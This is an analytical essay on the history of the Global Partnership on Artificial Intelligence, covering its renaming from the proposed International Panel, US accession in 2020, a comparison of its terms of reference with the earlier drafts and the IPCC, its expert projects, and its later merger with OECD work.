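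The overlap with the OECD explains the new secretariat better than it explains the name. Trudeau's office said on 26 August that Canada and France had developed the partnership with other countries and the OECD, and two months later the OECD had the secretariat. According to Wyckoff, the Americans supported hosting the partnership there, and Canada and France welcomed the legal and administrative convenience, although they had envisioned an independent institution under their own leadership. Macron had also been counting on OECD support since 2018. A body called a panel could have had an OECD secretariat too, although "partnership" suits an initiative that depends on another organisation for its staff.

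There is less evidence that the sponsors chose the name to include more countries and stakeholders. "Global Partnership" sounds more open than "International Panel", and four countries from outside the G7 took part in the Biarritz text. But the mandate of December 2018 already included industry and civil society, and India and New Zealand had expressed interest in the panel under its old name. The negotiations also did not become noticeably more open after the summit. Science|Business reported in November that they had mainly involved French and Canadian officials. Japan had been among the interested countries in May, but Koichi Akaishi, its vice minister for innovation policy, said that his government was not taking part yet, "because the idea is not so clear for us at the moment".

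A more mundane explanation is that "partnership" was a popular word at Biarritz. Besides the partnership for information and democracy, there was a Biarritz Partnership on Gender Equality, which Canada joined. The French hosts may have wanted their AI project to have a matching name. This is a guess, but it would explain the change of name without pressure from anyone.

American pressure probably played some part in the new name, given Wyckoff's recollection and the need for American consent, but the evidence is only one flawed account and a coincidence of dates. The lack of a launch in August is probably no stronger as evidence, although one had been publicly promised and only the United States was holding back. Canada and France, which had made the promise, could have launched the partnership without the United States, as they were preparing to do by January, and in August they probably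 had nothing ready to launch. In late October Ghallab said governments were still negotiating how it would work, and in November the negotiators hoped only for a general understanding by the end of the year.

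## What the Global Partnership was set up to do

The United States joined the partnership on 28 May 2020, at a video conference of G7 science and technology ministers. The US held the G7 presidency that year, and Michael Kratsios led the meeting with Kelvin Droegemeier, President Trump's science adviser. The founding members issued their joint statement on 15 June, though some news reports, including FedScoop's *The US joined a global AI partnership for coronavirus recovery*, treated 28 May as the launch.

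### Why the United States joined

Kratsios justified joining mainly by pointing to China. In Bloomberg's *U.S. Will Join G-7 AI Pact, Citing Threat From China* (2020), he acknowledged that the administration had generally been sceptical of multilateral agreements, but he thought this one was important for checking China's use of AI for surveillance. He compared it to a 2019 meeting in Prague, where the United States and 31 other countries had agreed on 5G security standards that many people took to be aimed at Huawei and ZTE. He also cited a new example from the pandemic, a Chinese system that gave people a colour-coded health score and limited their movements based on it.

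Cédric O had also cited Chinese surveillance, but as a reason for common rules. Kratsios wanted a group of democracies that would counter Chinese influence over technical standards without setting any standards itself. He told the Associated Press that a year of negotiations and "changes to the group's scope" had led the United States to join (*US Joins International AI Panel*, published in Manufacturing Business Technology).

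Kratsios did not list the changes, but the founding documents suggest two. The panel's mandate, published by the Prime Minister of Canada in December 2018, called for analysis to "guide AI policy development". The founding statement of June 2020 omits that phrase and credits the OECD with "international AI policy leadership". The members also took their shared values from the OECD Recommendation, which American officials had helped to write, instead of the draft declaration that the Government of Canada released in May 2019. Bloomberg reports that the United States had stayed out partly because it feared a conflict with the OECD's framework, so this second change directly addressed an American objection.

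Neither change took away a power to make rules, since the drafts had not given the panel one. Kratsios may have negotiated mostly for an explicit assurance on a point the sponsors had left open.

### The founding statement

Fourteen countries and the European Union signed GPAI's *Joint Statement from founding members of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence* (2020). The countries were the G7 members, Australia, India, Mexico, New Zealand, Singapore, Slovenia and South Korea. The European Union had not yet finished joining. Its member states agreed only in February 2021 that the Commission should sign the letter of intent, according to the Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2021).

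The members wanted to "bridge the gap between theory and practice on AI" by supporting research and applied activities. The four working groups, the OECD secretariat and the two centres of expertise followed the negotiators' 2019 plan. The experts would also look at how AI could help with the response to COVID-19, and the centres would support the experts' "practical projects". Science|Business' *Global artificial intelligence research council launches* reports that the Montreal centre took on responsible AI and data governance, while the Paris centre took on the future of work, and innovation and commercialisation.

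The word "assessment" does not appear, although the working groups could assess practical projects as well as carry them out. The partnership was also meant to support research, which the IPCC does not do. Still, the founders expected its "scientific and technical work" to strengthen the evidence for policy, and they left policy leadership to the OECD. On paper, this division moved the partnership away from policy and towards science, though more towards doing and applying science than reviewing it.

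The OECD had described the partnership in similar terms in 2019. Global Government Forum quotes the OECD as expecting "long-term reflection from the scientific community" and from industry experts. A body could provide such reflection without reviewing the literature as the IPCC does.

### The panel's drafts and the partnership's terms

GPAI's *Terms of Reference* (2022) sets out its mandate in much more detail. The partnership's council approved this revised text in Tokyo on 22 November 2022, more than two years after the founding and when the United States had a different president, so some clauses may be newer than the partnership.

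| Question | IPAI, in the texts of December 2018 and May 2019 | GPAI, in the terms of November 2022 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mission | "Support and guide the responsible adoption of AI" | The same words, with gender equality, the environment and the UN's development goals added |
| Main work | Analysis to guide policy; reports, and in 2018 also "assessments" | "Applied projects"; sharing analysis; assessing information about AI's impacts |
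| Who requests work | Members | Experts propose projects; member governments approve them |
| Who writes reports | A yearly plenary of experts | Working groups of experts; the full expert group writes an annual report |
| Who adopts reports | The panel, by no stated procedure | The experts leading each project approve its output; ministers "welcome" and discuss it |
| What governments commit to | Ten shared values; to "consider and advance" the panel's conclusions | The OECD's AI principles; a share of the secretariat's costs; nothing legally binding |
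| What happens to a member that ignores the values | No procedure | Ministers can expel it by a two-thirds vote |
| Exclusions | None | "High-level AI norms or policy"; national defence |

The mission hardly changed apart from additions that broadened it, and these did not all come at once. *An introduction to the Global Partnership on AI's work on data governance*, an article on the OECD's AI site, quotes a mission statement that already mentions the development goals but not gender equality or the environment, so it evidently follows a different version from the 2022 terms.

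The exclusions are the best evidence for a narrower mandate. The panel's mandate included geopolitical developments, and the drafts did not rule out military questions, whereas the 2022 terms exclude all work on national defence. The exclusion of norms and policy narrows the mandate less than it seems to, because projects are still meant to inform members' policies, experts may make practical recommendations, and ministers may issue public recommendations based on the experts' work.

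The 2022 terms reduce the governments' role more than the experts', because they drop the promise to carry the experts' conclusions forward. The statement that membership creates no legal obligations adds little, since the drafts created none.

The later text is stricter in some respects. Members normally pay equal shares of the secretariat's budget, and a member that abandons the shared values can lose its seat. Any single member can also block a planned collaboration in which an outside body would give a project significant money or support. The panel's drafts contain nothing comparable, though they were only outlines.

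The secretariat's independence was less settled in the drafts than the Canadian version suggests. The organisational page from the Direction générale des Entreprises has the same text as the Canadian one, except that it omits "independent" before "Secretariat". The French government may therefore have had fewer reservations about placing the secretariat at the OECD.

### A sentence from the IPCC

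Paragraph 5 of the 2022 terms also commits GPAI to assessing the "scientific, technical and socio-economic information" relevant to understanding AI's impacts, on a "comprehensive, objective, open, and transparent basis". The panel's drafts had not put this commitment so clearly.

Canada and France had already borrowed one phrase of this from the IPCC in June 2018, but the match here is much closer. The principles that the IPCC (1998) approved in Vienna define its role with the same verb, the same four adjectives in the same order and the same description of the information. The GPAI sentence even keeps "options for adaptation and mitigation", which are the two standard responses to climate change and fit rather awkwardly into a text on AI. The resemblance seems very unlikely to be accidental.

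The December 2018 mandate and the May 2019 drafts do not use this wording, so the partnership's terms are closer to the IPCC's language than the texts written for the panel are. Judged by wording alone, the commitment to scientific assessment became stronger after the change of name.

The sentence already appears in GPAI's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2021), so the Tokyo revision did not introduce it. But the partnership updated that document in November 2021, when Joe Biden had been president for ten months. If the sentence was in the terms of June 2020, the Trump administration accepted language copied from the IPCC, which would count against Andrew Wyckoff's recollection that the administration wanted no association with that body. If the members added it in 2021, it is not evidence of what the United States would accept in 2020.

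The emphasis on applied work predates the 2022 terms. In November 2020, the partnership's working group on responsible AI wrote in *Responsible Development, Use and Governance of AI* that the founders had created GPAI "to undertake and support applied AI projects". The 2022 terms put such projects first in the work programme, immediately before the sentence on assessment. A GPAI framework paper on data governance quotes terms of reference under which that group would "collate evidence, shape research, undertake applied AI projects". The 2022 terms do not contain this phrase, so it probably comes from an earlier version that listed evidence and applied work together.

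GPAI took the description of its role from the IPCC but did not adopt the IPCC's supporting procedures. Under those procedures, IPCC members who cannot agree on a report explain their differences and can have them recorded.

Under the 2022 terms, GPAI experts send drafts to the member governments for comment, and other experts review the finished work before it goes to the council. The experts involved are responsible for the work, and every report carries a disclaimer about whose views it represents. Because governments do not have to accept the findings, no delegation can block wording it dislikes, but governments can also easily ignore the report.

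### What the experts produced

The first project of the working group on responsible AI is a good way to judge the partnership's intentions. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and Raja Chatila, a roboticist at Sorbonne University, chaired the group. Almost two thirds of its 30 members were academics, and 14 came from technical fields, so the group could have reviewed the state of AI research had it chosen to.

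At its second meeting, in August 2020, the group decided to review initiatives that promoted responsible AI, to find gaps and avoid duplicating other people's work. It gave the job to The Future Society, Nicolas Miailhe's think tank, on 28 September and received the finished report on 23 November.

The Future Society's *Areas for Future Action in Responsible AI* catalogues more than 200 initiatives and analyses 30 promising ones, covering among other things how effective they were, whether they could be extended to other countries and sectors, and how well they matched the OECD's principles. It assesses programmes rather than what research had established about AI. This corresponds best to a different task in the panel's 2018 mandate, which was to monitor work elsewhere and "identify gaps".

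Bengio and Chatila's group then planned committees on drug discovery, climate change, education, social media and governance. The drug discovery committee would look for ways to use AI to develop drugs that the market neglects, such as new antibiotics, and to license them on terms favourable to poor countries. The social media committee might help develop tools for detecting fake news. The governance committee could work on ways to audit AI systems for safety and fairness. This is closer to assessment, but it would assess individual products.

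Two years later, GPAI's *Multistakeholder Experts Group Plenary Annual Report* (2022) had chapters on the working groups' approaches, outputs, priorities and recommendations to governments. None reviewed AI research. The experts cited some studies as background to their projects, including one that found ethics guidelines converging on five principles. The report listed the social implications of foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind today's chatbots, among the priorities for future work.

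The terms allowed project reports to review the literature on their own subjects, and some may have done so. Such reviews would still fall far short of a regular assessment of the field, which the partnership was poorly equipped to produce. According to the 2021 GPAI document, its 100 to 150 experts volunteered about six to eight hours a month.

The experts were more involved in policy than the terms might suggest. In the 2022 annual report, they recommended that governments "consider the merits" of a formal framework for regulating AI or of guidelines for industry. Joanna Shields, who chaired the expert group, wrote in her foreword that GPAI's role was to "set the standards" for using the technology. She probably meant this loosely, but Kratsios said his team had worked to exclude that role.

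### Application or assessment

Shields had a reasonable case for applied work. The annual report counts more than 600 proposals, strategies and guidelines for responsible AI, and notes that organisations agreed on the principles but differed greatly in how they applied them. Another survey would not have fixed that, but a tested method for sharing health data might have helped. Shields praised the projects for producing "useful, practical tools".

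Such tools are worth the effort only if somebody uses them. In the same report, the experts' main request was for a stronger relationship with the member governments, which they asked to adopt projects and support them on a larger scale. Since this was the experts' first priority, governments were probably not doing so already.

Others continued to want an assessment body. In October 2023 the Carnegie Endowment (2023) published a proposal for an International Panel on AI Safety, which would begin as a "purely fact-finding exercise". The panel would regularly evaluate AI's capabilities and risks and the likely dates of technical milestones, using agreed measures where possible, and would have stable funding to protect its independence. The reasoning was that governments needed an objective, expert account of where the technology stood and where it was going. The proposal makes most sense if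 GPAI, then three years old, had not supplied such an account.

I think the demand for assessment was the better founded of the two, at least as a reason for having an international body.

A country can run applied projects alone or with a few partners, but other governments will not trust an account of the evidence that it produces by itself. GPAI relied on volunteers who gave a day a month, so it could not have done both jobs well.

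At a summit in New Delhi in July 2024, GPAI and the OECD merged their work on AI into an "integrated partnership", which GPAI (2024) describes as operating on an equal footing.

Governments turned to a new United Nations body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, for scientific assessment. A March 2025 draft of its mandate, quoted in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025), called for "multidisciplinary, independent and evidence-based scientific assessments" of AI's opportunities, risks, capabilities and impacts. In February 2026 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, announced that the panel's 40 experts had been confirmed, according to Digital Watch's *Why science metters in global AI governance* (2026). The panel's first report was ready for the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which opened in Geneva on 6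 July 2026. Tanner and colleagues note that the UN convened all 193 member states for the dialogue.
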